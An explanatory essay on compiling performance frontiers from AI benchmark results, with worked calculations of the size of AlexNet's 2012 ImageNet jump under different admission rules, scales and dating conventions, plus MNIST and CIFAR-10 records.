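# Building a performance frontier from published AI results

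## What a performance frontier is and which choices build it

Machine learning researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with fixed data and a fixed way of scoring. As Hardt (2025) describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers split the data into a training set, which they may use in any way they like to train their systems, and a test set, which they use to rank the finished systems. When the task is to recognise what a photograph shows, the usual score is the error rate, the share of test images that a system labels wrongly. The state of the art is the lowest error rate anyone has reached so far, and a performance frontier is the record of the state of the art over time.

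A performance frontier shows how fast a field has moved and whether its pace changed. The change at issue here came around 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took over image recognition. If the takeover broke with earlier progress, the frontier should bend or jump at about that date. A frontier has to be compiled from papers and competition tables, and whoever compiles it must decide which results count and when each one happened.

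### The running record

Call the frontier F. Its value at date t is

F(t) = the best score among admitted results dated t or earlier.

"Best" means highest for accuracy and lowest for error rates. The curve stays flat until a result beats the record, then steps to the new value, so it can never get worse. Yin and Wang (2026) use the same definition in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, but they count attempts instead of using dates as the formula above does. Their frontier after n attempts is the maximum of the first n scores.

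They applied it to about 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1. The AI data, covering 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms, came from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results. In every domain they found long stretches without a record, followed by several records close together. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used data from the same website in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* to sort 1,079 record curves from computer vision and language processing by shape. Of these, 460 looked like steady growth, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply.

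So a plateau followed by a burst is fairly ordinary behaviour for a frontier, and finding one near 2012 is weak evidence that anything unusual happened. (Yin and Wang's regularities concern when records fall. They leave open how big the steps are, and an unusually big step would still be informative.)

A second caution is that a frontier tends to advance as more people attempt a benchmark, even if nobody is getting better at it. Suppose that every attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The n-th attempt then has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, and the expected number of records in n attempts grows like the logarithm of n, reaching about seven and a half in the first thousand. Yin and Wang show that real records arrive faster than this, though more slowly than in proportion to the number of attempts.

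Most results never reach the frontier. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. They argue that the results below the "SOTA front" (for state of the art) capture an important part of the research activity. Anyone compiling a frontier has a more practical reason to keep these results, because one that is below the frontier under one admission rule may be the record under a stricter rule.

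### Which results get in

All results on a frontier must come from the same test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but scores do not, even between similar datasets. So a 20% error rate on one collection of photographs does not belong on a curve built from another. After settling on a test set, whoever builds the frontier has five more choices to make.

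The first choice is between published and competition results. Competition organisers score the entries, whereas authors of papers usually score their own methods. They do so on test sets that machine learning researchers have put on the internet and that, as Hardt notes, statisticians would have kept locked away. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a new machine learning method is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art on a relevant benchmark, which gives authors a strong incentive to report a record and little incentive to report a near miss. The two kinds of record may also advance at different speeds, because other groups can see a published method but not a rival's unfinished competition entry. In a series of programming contests that Yin and Wang examined, entrants set about 2.3 times as many records in periods when they could see the leading solution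 as in periods when they could not.

The compiler also chooses whether to include ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models into one answer. An ensemble usually does somewhat better than its members and takes correspondingly more computation to run. Including ensembles changes what the frontier measures, from how good a single model has become to the best answer anyone could produce by any means.

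Extra training data raises a similar problem. Some systems train only on the benchmark's own training set, while others also use additional images or recordings. When a system trained on extra data sets a record, the result may be due more to the data than to the method. Hardt says a model trained on material close to the test is like a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

The last two choices are whether to count unreviewed work and how to date results. They are connected because a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, may later be accepted by a conference. The result could then be dated to either the preprint or the conference. The gap can be half a year or more, which is a lot on a curve whose interesting part lasts two or three years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which explains how that research group looked for sudden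 jumps in the history of many technologies, has a cautious rule for uncertain dates. An improvement known only to have come between 2010 and 2015 is recorded under 2015. Dating results this way never places progress earlier than it happened, but it can put several improvements on the same late date and so create a false jump.

### Level shifts, slope changes and size in years

A break is a departure from the earlier trend, and it can be a level shift or a slope change. If an error rate has been falling by 1 point a year, a level shift might be a drop of 8 points in 2012, followed by a return to 1 point a year. A slope change might be a drop of 3 points a year from 2012 onward. The first is a one-time gain, while the second is a lasting increase in the field's rate of progress. One result after the break isn't enough to tell which occurred, and with two it is still mostly guesswork.

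To compare breaks across benchmarks one needs a unit, and percentage points will not do, since 4 points may be a decade's work on one test set and a slow year on another. AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

size in years = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed since the old record.

For error rates, the numerator is the old record minus the new one, so that an improvement is positive. AI Impacts gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200 units of progress would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years passed, so the size of the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps catching up from counting as a jump. If nothing happens for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once, the size is zero. The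 group calls a jump substantial if its size is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

For the falling error rate above, the formula gives the level shift a size of 7 years in 2012 and zero afterwards. It gives the slope change a size of 2 years in 2012 and another 2 in 2013. A run of such small surprises eventually becomes the new trend, and AI Impacts switches to a faster rate after two in a row.

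The earlier rate is the weak point of this calculation. AI Impacts uses the average rate of progress between the first and last points of whatever period the researcher judges to be the current trend. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, because a new point off the line is unsurprising when the data are sparse or irregular. Ott and colleagues don't use the earlier rate. They divide each step by the total gain between the first and last records on the benchmark. This works for comparing many benchmarks on one map, but it makes the size of an old jump depend on later results. A 4-point step is 40% of the total when the record has moved by 10 points, and 31% once later work has brought the total to 13.

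The scale used for the error rate matters as much as the rate itself. Going from 50% error to 49% and going from 2% to 1% are both improvements of one point, but the second halves the remaining errors and is presumably much harder. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore considers the logarithm of the error rate and the reciprocal (1/error) more likely than the raw rate to follow a straight line. Its estimate for AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, is 3 years on the raw error rate, 4 on the logarithm and 6 on the reciprocal.

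As long as errors are falling, the jump becomes larger relative to earlier progress with each move from raw error to log error to 1/error, whatever the data. Suppose the error falls from e₀ to e₁ during the earlier period and from e₁ to e₂ in the jump. On the raw scale, the jump as a multiple of the earlier progress is (e₁ − e₂)/(e₀ − e₁). On the reciprocal scale, the multiple is the raw one times e₀/e₂, which is greater than 1 because the error has fallen. The logarithmic scale gives a multiple between these two.

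The transformed scales don't settle the matter either. Test sets contain mislabelled examples, as Ott and colleagues point out, so a perfect score may be out of reach for any system, and close to that limit the logarithm overstates how much progress remains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark cannot separate a really bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%. The assumed shape of the trend can even determine whether there are any jumps. For the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts eleven jumps of more than ten years in tonnage and six in displacement if growth is assumed to be linear or exponential. It counts none under a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential.

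### What a looser rule can do

Loosening the admission rule, for example by including ensembles as well as single models, does not necessarily make the break look bigger, even when it adds better results.

Let S(t) be the frontier of error rates at date t under the strict rule, and L(t) the frontier under the loose rule, which admits everything the strict rule admits and possibly more. Each frontier is the minimum error rate among the results admitted by that date, and adding results cannot raise the minimum, so L(t) ≤ S(t) at every date. Let g(t) = S(t) − L(t) be the improvement from using the loose rule, which is zero or positive.

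Now pick a date a before the break and a date b after it. Under the strict rule the drop is S(a) − S(b). Under the loose rule it is

L(a) − L(b) = [S(a) − S(b)] + g(b) − g(a).

The looser rule enlarges the drop only if it improves the record more after the break than before it, meaning g(b) is greater than g(a). If g(a) is greater, the drop shrinks.

AI Impacts relies on the same inequality for the SS Great Eastern, the giant steamship of the 1850s. There is no long series for the size of ships in general, but there is one for the Royal Navy. The record for all ships can never be lower than the navy's record, and the two were equal when a recent navy ship was the largest in the world. Up to that point, the general record had therefore risen no faster than the naval one. Using the naval rate for the general record can then only understate the Great Eastern's lead, which AI Impacts puts at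 around 400 years.

The same applies to dates. If preprints come before conferences, then at any date t, dating results by preprint lets in everything that dating by conference does, and perhaps more, so it is the looser rule. Competition results and published results need not contain one another, so the inequality applies only when comparing either collection with the two combined.

The result concerns the drop between two dates, but a break's size in years also depends on the earlier rate of progress, which a looser rule may change. The comparison of g(a) with g(b) also has to use the same scale as the break. Suppose a looser rule lowers the record error before the break from 30% to 28% and the record after it from 10% to 8.5%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to 19.5, but the factor by which the error falls grows from 3 to 3.3. Two compilers could therefore correctly report opposite effects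 of the same decision.

### Five invented results

Five made-up results illustrate this. A single model, A, reaches an error rate of 30% in 2009. An ensemble, B, reaches 24% in 2010, and a single model, C, reaches 28% in 2011. Another single model, D, reaches 20%, and its paper appears as a preprint in November 2012 and at a conference in June 2013. An ensemble, E, reaches 17% later in 2013. The table shows the record error rate at the end of each year, in per cent, under four admission rules.

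| Admission rule | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models, preprint dates | 30 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Single models and ensembles, preprint dates | 30 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| Single models, conference dates | 30 | 30 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Single models and ensembles, conference dates | 30 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 17 |

With single models and preprint dates there is an 8-point drop in 2012, and it looks dramatic. Letting in ensembles cuts the drop to 4 points. B had already improved the 2011 record by 4 points, whereas no ensemble improves on D in 2012, so g(b) − g(a) is 0 − 4 and the drop loses exactly that. With ensembles and conference dates, 2012 is a year without any progress, and a 7-point drop falls in 2013. D has vanished from that row. It held the record for part of 2013, and a monthly curve would show it, but by December E had overtaken it. (Ott and colleagues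 kept the best result per task and month when they drew their maps, which loses less.)

The four rows differ more when size is measured in years. Counting in whole years, the single-model record with preprint dates fell by 1 point a year between 2009 and 2011. The 2012 drop therefore equals 8 years of progress made in one year, which gives it a size of 7 years. The same drop has a size of about 8.8 years on the log scale and 11 on the reciprocal scale. When ensembles count, the earlier rate is 6 points a year, from A to B, and the 4-point drop two years later equals less than a year of progress. Its size is −1.3 years, which means the supposed breakthrough fell short of the earlier rate.

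Two results a year apart are arguably too few to establish a trend, so a compiler could reasonably include the flat year 2011 in the earlier period. The earlier rate is then 3 points a year, the jump is measured from the end of 2011, and its size is +0.3 years. For the 7-point drop in 2013, the same decision changes the size from −1.8 years to +2.5. With so few results before the break, whether the quiet years count as part of the old trend may matter more than any of the admission rules, and a compiler who reports a size in years should state which convention they used.

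### Reporting every defensible rule

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable options at every step of preparing the data, build a data set for each consistent combination of options, run the same analysis on all of them, and report all the results. They applied it to a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which had found that women's religiosity varied with fertility and relationship status. The study reported a significant effect in its first experiment (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. found 120 defensible ways to prepare the same data, and 7 of them gave a significant effect. For the second experiment, 88 of 210 did. A grid of the individual results showed that much of the variation in the second experiment depended on how women who were dating a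 single partner were classified.

For a frontier, the method means computing the curve and the break under every defensible admission rule. Five choices with two options each make 32 frontiers, or fewer if some combinations make no sense, and a spreadsheet is enough to compute them.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that the method treats good and bad options alike. Suppose that one option is clearly better in each of five two-way choices. Only one of the 32 combinations (about 3%) uses the better option every time. The other 31 each include at least one worse option, so the median or mean of all the results is almost uninformative. They propose sorting the choices beforehand into those where the options are equivalent on principle, those where one is better, and those where nobody knows, and treating the results for the uncertain ones as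 exploratory.

Steegen et al. had already partly addressed this objection. They accept that the options need not be interchangeable and that readers can argue for some over others. They also accept that where one option is unambiguously the most appropriate, variation across that choice is uninformative and can be dropped. With a full grid, a reader who rejects a rule can ignore its cells. That seems a good answer as long as the full grid is shown. It is much weaker once somebody reduces the grid to one number, and Steegen et al. themselves suggest averaging the p-values as a reasonable first step.

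Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman are more skeptical of multiverse analysis in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, even though Gelman helped invent it. They relay a warning about an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be true. If 24 of 32 frontiers show a break in 2012, that does not make the break 75% likely, because the 32 curves share most of their data and the count depends on which options the compiler thought to list. It is safer to conclude that any outcome a defensible rule produces is possible. Rohrer and colleagues also worry that researchers may decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result, so it is better for a compiler to fix the list of rules before computing anything.

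They add that a multiverse misleads when its analyses answer different questions, and some of the choices behind a frontier change the question. Preprint and conference dates are both ways to date a result's arrival, and the earlier date is usually better for that purpose. Single models and ensembles, however, answer different questions. In the invented example, single-model performance improved by 8 points in 2012 and the best available system improved by 4. Both figures are correct, but their average, 6 points, measures neither improvement.

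## ImageNet, 2010 to 2012: one competition and several AlexNet scores

The best-known evidence for a break in 2012 comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. The organisers chose 1,000 categories and gave every team about 1.2 million training images, plus 50,000 validation images for checking and tuning their systems. They scored the entries on at least 100,000 new photographs whose labels they withheld.

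The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, lowered it to 16.4% or 15.3%, depending on which of the team's two entries one counts. They also reported 18.2% for a single network. The runner-up had 26.2%, so AlexNet would have won easily with any of these scores. It is harder to say how large the improvement was, or whether progress was any faster afterwards.

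### Five guesses per image

All of these figures are top-5 error rates. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that labelling every object in more than a million images would have been too expensive, so each image has one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system has no way of knowing which of the two the label names. The rules therefore let it name five categories, and the answer is correct if any of them matches:

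error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ).

N is the number of test images, Cᵢ is the label of image i, and cᵢⱼ is the system's j-th guess for that image, for j from 1 to 5. The function d is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any guess is right, so the formula gives the share of images on which all five are wrong.

The organisers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the system's most confident guess, and a measure that penalised wrong guesses less the closer they were to the right answer. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

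Wrong labels and sampling error are too small to explain the ten-point gap between AlexNet and the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. They also estimated the sampling error by repeatedly drawing images at random from the test set and rescoring the entries. The 99.9% interval is 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet, which scored 16.4%, and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

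### How one team got several scores

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. It has 60 million parameters and learned its features directly from the pixels. The 2010 and 2011 winners instead computed hand-designed descriptions of small patches, turned these into one long vector per image, and trained linear classifiers on the vectors.

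In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe how they obtained each score. One network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks gave 16.4%. They also trained a network with an extra layer on the whole Fall 2011 release of ImageNet, which had 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then trained it further on the challenge data. That network alone reached 16.6%. Averaging the predictions of two networks trained this way with those of the original five gave 15.3%.

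AlexNet therefore has four scores, depending on whether the frontier admits averages of several networks and whether it admits extra training data. Averaging lowers the error by 1.8 points without the extra data and by 1.3 points with it. Extra data lowers the error by 1.6 points for a single network and by 1.1 points for the average, although the additional layer may account for some of that reduction.

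The scores of 16.4% and 15.3% are official. ImageNet's 2012 results page lists them as 0.16422, "using only supplied training data", and 0.15315, with the Fall 2011 release. The 18.2% is the AlexNet team's own measurement on the validation images. They could not compute test errors for every model because the organisers held the labels, but they report that validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 points in their experience. A Berkeley team rebuilt the network and entered it the following year, which provides a rough outside check. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists its score as 19.2%. The Berkeley team attributed the one-point difference to leaving out a step that varies the colours of the training images.

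Even the "single" network's score comes from averaging its predictions over ten versions of each image (five crops and their mirror images). Without this averaging, its error on the 2010 test images rises from 17.0% to 18.3%. A compiler who excludes ensembles would probably still accept the ten-crop score, since it comes from one trained model, but should state this in the rule.

The paper's abstract compares 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, a lead of 10.9 points. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team, had also combined several classifiers, but Russakovsky and colleagues list no outside data for it. When both entries use only the supplied data, the lead is 9.8 points.

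The organisers mostly kept entries with outside data apart. ImageNet's slides on the 2012 results list the lowest error rates for the three years as 0.28, 0.26 and 0.16, and Russakovsky and colleagues say they compare years using only entries that used only the supplied data. They mistakenly break this rule once, for the related task of also drawing a box around the object. They report that error fell from 33.5% in 2012 to 25.3% in 2014, but 33.5% is AlexNet's score with outside data, and its score without outside data was 34.2%.

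AI Impacts uses 16.4% as AlexNet's error in its study of AlexNet, and 15.3% in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The difference doesn't matter for the second page, because AlexNet would have been the first challenge entry to beat the human median with any of its scores. AI Impacts had five people try the task, and their median accuracy was 81%, or 19% error. For the point at which machines overtook a trained human, who had 5.1% error, the page uses a single network from 2015 with 4.5% error. Treating the page's two machine scores as a trend would compare an ensemble that used extra data with a single network, and would show error falling by a factor of 3.4 in three years. Between single networks, the factor is about 4.

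### Nine sizes for one jump

AI Impacts used the change from 2010 to 2011 as the earlier trend. It calculated how many years the jump would have taken at that rate, then subtracted the one year that passed. The full calculation for the 16.4% score follows.

The record raw error rate fell by 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet, and then by 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points with AlexNet. At the earlier rate, the AlexNet jump is worth 9.4/2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years of progress beyond the one year that passed.

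On the logarithm of the error rate, the earlier improvement is ln(28.2/25.8) = 0.089 and the jump is ln(25.8/16.4) = 0.453. The size is 0.453/0.089 − 1 = 4.1 years. (AI Impacts uses logarithms to base 2, which gives the same answer because the base cancels.)

Using the reciprocal of the error rate, the earlier improvement is 1/25.8 − 1/28.2 = 0.00330 and the jump is 1/16.4 − 1/25.8 = 0.02222, so the size of the jump is 5.7 years. Rounded, the three sizes match the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports.

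For the other two scores, only the jump changes. With 18.2%, the jump is 7.6 points on the raw scale, 0.349 on the log scale and 0.01619 on the reciprocal scale. With 15.3%, it is 10.5 points, 0.523 and 0.02660 on the same scales. The table gives each jump in years.

| Scale | 18.2% (one network) | 16.4% (five networks) | 15.3% (seven networks, extra data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
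| Log of error rate | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1/error rate | 3.9 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

Every cell shows a jump, and the largest is a little over three times the smallest. All fall well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the group concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of that size on any of the three scales.

That conclusion is correct but less informative than it seems. On the raw scale, a system that made no errors in 2012 would have had a size of 25.8/2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years, so no entry could have passed the test. To reach ten years, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 9.7% on the log scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. The 2013 winner had an error rate of 11.7%, so it would have failed on the log scale even if it had been entered in 2012. A ten-year threshold makes sense for a record that goes back decades, but this one went back only two years.

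Because the record is short, the sizes are also sensitive to errors in the 2011 score. That score is both the end of the earlier trend and the start of the jump, so an error that makes one larger makes the other smaller. In 2012, entries with similar error rates had 99.9% intervals of nearly half a point either way. If the 2011 winner had scored 25.4% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's raw size with 16.4% would be 2.2 years, and with 26.2% it would be 3.9. This range is wider than the one in the top row of the table, so an unlucky draw of test images in 2011 could matter more than the choice between AlexNet's scores.

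### The earlier winners were ensembles too

A frontier should apply the same rule before and after the break, and both the 16.4% and 15.3% columns do. The 16.4% column allows ensembles and only supplied data throughout. The 15.3% column also allows outside data, but Russakovsky and colleagues list no outside-data entries for 2010 or 2011, so the earlier record is unchanged and the whole 1.1-point gain is added to the jump.

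The 18.2% column fails this test because it gives a single network's score, while ensembles had set the earlier record. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the 2010 winner averaged the predictions of six models trained on different features. ImageNet's 2010 results show how much such combinations helped. The winning team scored 28.2% with two ways of coding the image features but 34.6% with one, which was worse than the 33.6% scored by the second-placed team, from Xerox Research Centre Europe.

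It is debatable whether Xerox's 33.6% was the best single-model result of 2010, because the published results include only a brief description of the system. If it was, the single-model record fell by 15.4 points between 2010 and 2012, from 33.6% to 18.2%. With ensembles included, the record fell by 11.8 points, from 28.2% to 16.4%. This drop is smaller because ensembles improved the 2010 record by 5.4 points but the 2012 record by only 1.8.

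This reverses the impression the table gives. AlexNet's jump looks smaller with the single-network score than with the five-network score only because the earlier record stays the same. Measuring the jump in years for single models would also require a single-model score from 2011, which the challenge's published scores don't list separately.

### A test set that changed and one that did not

The competition's three scores come from three different test sets. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly to remove those that are hard to draw a box around, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 the organisers replaced another 90 with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed about the same, but I don't expect that to guarantee equal difficulty.

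 Breeds of dog look a good deal more alike than most pairs of categories.

Several results suggest that the 2012 test was harder. The Xerox team, which had won in 2011 with 25.8% error, entered again in 2012 with colleagues from the French institute INRIA. They reported that better training had improved their validation results by about 2% over the previous year's method, yet their test error was 27.1%. The University of Amsterdam reported an error rate about 8% lower than that of its 2011 system on the validation set, but its official error fell only from 31.0% to 29.6%, a relative drop of less than 5%. AlexNet's single network had 17.0% error on the 2010 test images and 18.2% on the 2012 validation images. The training data also changed, so none of these comparisons isolates the difficulty of the test, but all of them suggest it increased. If it did, the competition record understates AlexNet's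 improvement.

In ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 results, AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so the dog breeds don't explain its lead over its rivals.

Using the 2010 test set alone avoids the problem. The organisers later released its labels, so researchers could keep reporting results on it. Krizhevsky and colleagues give three results: 28.2% from the 2010 competition, 25.7% from a 2011 paper by Jorge Sánchez and Florent Perronnin of the Xerox team, and 17.0% for AlexNet's single network. Counting one year between consecutive results, the jump's size is 2.5 years on the raw scale, 3.5 on the log scale and 4.8 on the reciprocal scale. All three are larger than the table's sizes for the single network, even though the 25.7% also comes from averaging two classifiers.

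A drawback of a fixed test set is that authors score their own models. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 data because the labels were available, so some of their choices may have suited those images. Their official 2012 scores suggest that any such advantage was small compared with the jump in accuracy.

Published results are also less regularly spaced than those of a yearly competition. If the 2011 paper came nine months after the 2010 results and AlexNet eighteen months after that, the earlier rate would be 3.3 points a year, and the raw size would fall from 2.5 years to 1.1.

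Switching from top-5 to top-1 error changes the size in years more than changing the test set or the AlexNet score does. On the 2010 test set, the same three results have top-1 errors of 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%. The earlier improvement is 1.4 points, compared with 8.2 for AlexNet, which gives a size of 4.9 years on the raw scale, almost double the top-5 figure. The log and reciprocal sizes are 5.6 and 6.4 years. As the organisers said, the choice of measure didn't affect the ranking, but it does affect the gaps between entries, which determine the size in years.

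### The winners after 2012

With supplied data, the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013, for a network from the company Clarifai, and to 6.7% in 2014, for Google's GoogLeNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015, for ResNet, a much deeper network, and 2.25% for 2017, the classification contest's last year. The textbook's list of winners skips 2011, so a plot of it shows a drop of almost 12 points between 2010 and 2012, with no earlier rate for comparison.

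Outside data mattered less each year. In 2013, Clarifai's best entry with outside data had 11.2% error, half a point better than its best without. In 2014 the organisers officially allowed outside data in a separate track, whose winner had 11.4%, far behind GoogLeNet's 6.7%. From 2012 to 2014, a frontier that admits outside data runs 15.3%, 11.2%, 6.7%, while the supplied-data frontier runs 16.4%, 11.7%, 6.7%. Admitting outside data makes the 2012 improvement 1.1 points larger and the total improvement over the next two years 1.1 points smaller.

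The later winners put AlexNet's jump in proportion. The next table measures each year's improvement as AI Impacts measured AlexNet's, always against the rate from 2010 to 2011 and with supplied-data scores. (AI Impacts would switch to a faster rate partway, but keeping the old one makes the years easier to compare.)

| Scale | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
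| Log of error rate | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 1/error rate | 5.7 | 6.4 | 18.3 | 38.7 |

On the raw scale, 2012 stands out. On the log scale, it is the first of four consecutive above-trend years, and two of the later three are further above the trend. On the reciprocal scale, 2012 has the smallest gain of the four, and 2014 and 2015 easily pass the ten-year threshold that AlexNet missed. Someone who believes the reciprocal is the natural scale should therefore say that the record sped up from 2012 and kept speeding up, rather than single out AlexNet's year.

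### A jump, a faster pace or both

If 2012 had brought only a one-time drop in error, progress at the 2010 to 2011 rate would have taken the error from 16.4% to 12.6% by 2015 using the log rate of about 9% a year, or to 9.2% using the raw rate of 2.4 points a year. The actual error in 2015 was 3.57%, so progress was much faster after 2012 than between 2010 and 2011.

It is unclear whether progress from 2010 to 2011 was typical. A straight line fits two points perfectly on any scale, so they can't show whether a line is the right shape or how much progress normally varies from year to year. For this reason, AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The low rate could equally be the field's normal pace, one slow year, or the early part of a curve that was already steepening.

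A 2013 result from the older methods makes the slow-year explanation less likely. A team from the National University of Singapore entered several systems that year, and the one listed in ImageNet's results as a "traditional framework" had an error rate of 22.4%. That is an average improvement of 1.9 points a year from 28.2% in 2010, or 0.077 a year on the log scale, against 0.089 between 2010 and 2011. The older methods therefore seem to have kept improving at about the earlier pace, perhaps slightly faster than the figures show if the later test was harder. With this longer trend as the earlier rate, AlexNet's 16.4% has a size of 3.9 years on the raw scale, 4.9 on the log scale and 6.3 on the reciprocal. The longer trend isn't a proper pre-2012 trend, because by 2013 many of the strongest teams had moved to neural networks.

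In another common reading of the ImageNet record, progress from 2010 to 2016 looks roughly linear, with a discontinuity in 2012, when plotted as the negative logarithm of the error rate. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so gains in accuracy had to get smaller, and a plot of accuracy appears to level off after 2012. The discontinuity contradicts AI Impacts less than it appears to, because a jump worth four years of progress is visible on a graph but well short of ten years.

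The "roughly linear" part is harder to accept. The log improvement was 0.089 between 2010 and 2011 and averaged 0.51 a year from 2012 to 2015, nearly six times as much, so a line with the same slope before and after a jump cannot fit both periods. A single line from 2010 to 2015 has a slope of 0.41 a year, and AlexNet's improvement of 0.45 is only slightly above that. The outlier is then 2011, when the record was 25.8% rather than the 18.7% expected from the line. A slow period followed by a fast one, with the change at AlexNet, fits the winning scores better than either line, though the slow period is a single interval.

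The growing number of teams may also explain some of the faster pace. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 teams with 123 entries in 2014. Most of the newcomers used convolutional networks, so the winning scores alone aren't enough to separate the method's contribution from that of the extra teams it attracted.

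## MNIST and CIFAR-10: unreviewed results and the date of a record

ImageNet's organisers scored the entries themselves and announced the winners once a year, so the date of AlexNet's record is hard to dispute. Most benchmarks have no such organisers, and researchers publish their own scores at any time, at a conference, in a preprint or on a personal web page. MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, have self-reported records that run through 2012. The dating rule hardly matters for MNIST, but the largest step on CIFAR-10 since 2010 falls in either 2011 or 2012, depending on when two undated scores first appeared on a web page.

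### The two image sets and their hand-kept tables

MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from two collections made by NIST, the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one collection, and high-school students wrote those in the other. NIST meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the employees' were much cleaner, so an experiment's result would have depended on which collection was used for training and which for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two, producing 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images with no writer in both sets.

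CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Like MNIST, it sets aside 10,000 images for testing, so one misclassified image adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate on either benchmark.

The usual starting points for the records are web pages by LeCun and Rodrigo Benenson. LeCun kept a table of MNIST results up to 2012. Benenson's *Classification datasets results* covers several image sets, with 50 results for MNIST and 49 for CIFAR-10, and gives the year and the conference or journal for each. On the companion page *Who is the best at X ?* he says that contributors sent in results and that he checked every entry once.

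Neither table is a frontier as it stands. Benenson's CIFAR-10 list has no entry from before 2011 and lacks the best paper of 2011, so the record error rate appears to fall by 10.5 points in 2012 when it fell by 9. The list also includes an unpublished 2011 entry, "Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10", whose 94% accuracy is a person's score. A program that picked the best entry for each year would treat that score as the 2011 record, and no machine on the list would beat it until 2015. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, imported Benenson's tables with a program and then edited the data by hand, which seems wise.

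Tables kept by hand also go out of date. In July 2013, the blog post *Convolutional neural network and CIFAR-10, part 3* still gave 11.21% as the lowest CIFAR-10 error, based on another blogger's list, although a paper at a major conference had reported 9.5% seven months earlier.

### MNIST from 1998 to 2013

The record below comes from LeCun's table, except for the 2013 score, which is from Benenson's.

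| Year | Record error (%) | Wrong test images | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.70 | 70 | Several convolutional networks combined |
| 2002 | 0.56 | 56 | Support vector machine |
| 2003 | 0.40 | 40 | Convolutional network |
| 2006 | 0.39 | 39 | Convolutional network |
| 2010 | 0.35 | 35 | Large plain network |
| 2011 | 0.27 | 27 | 7 convolutional networks |
| 2012 | 0.23 | 23 | 35 convolutional networks |
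| 2013 | 0.21 | 21 | Networks trained with DropConnect |

Convolutional networks, the family AlexNet belongs to, held the MNIST record in 1998. They lost it in 2002 to a support vector machine (a classifier from outside the neural network tradition) and regained it a year later, so they had already overtaken other methods before 2012.

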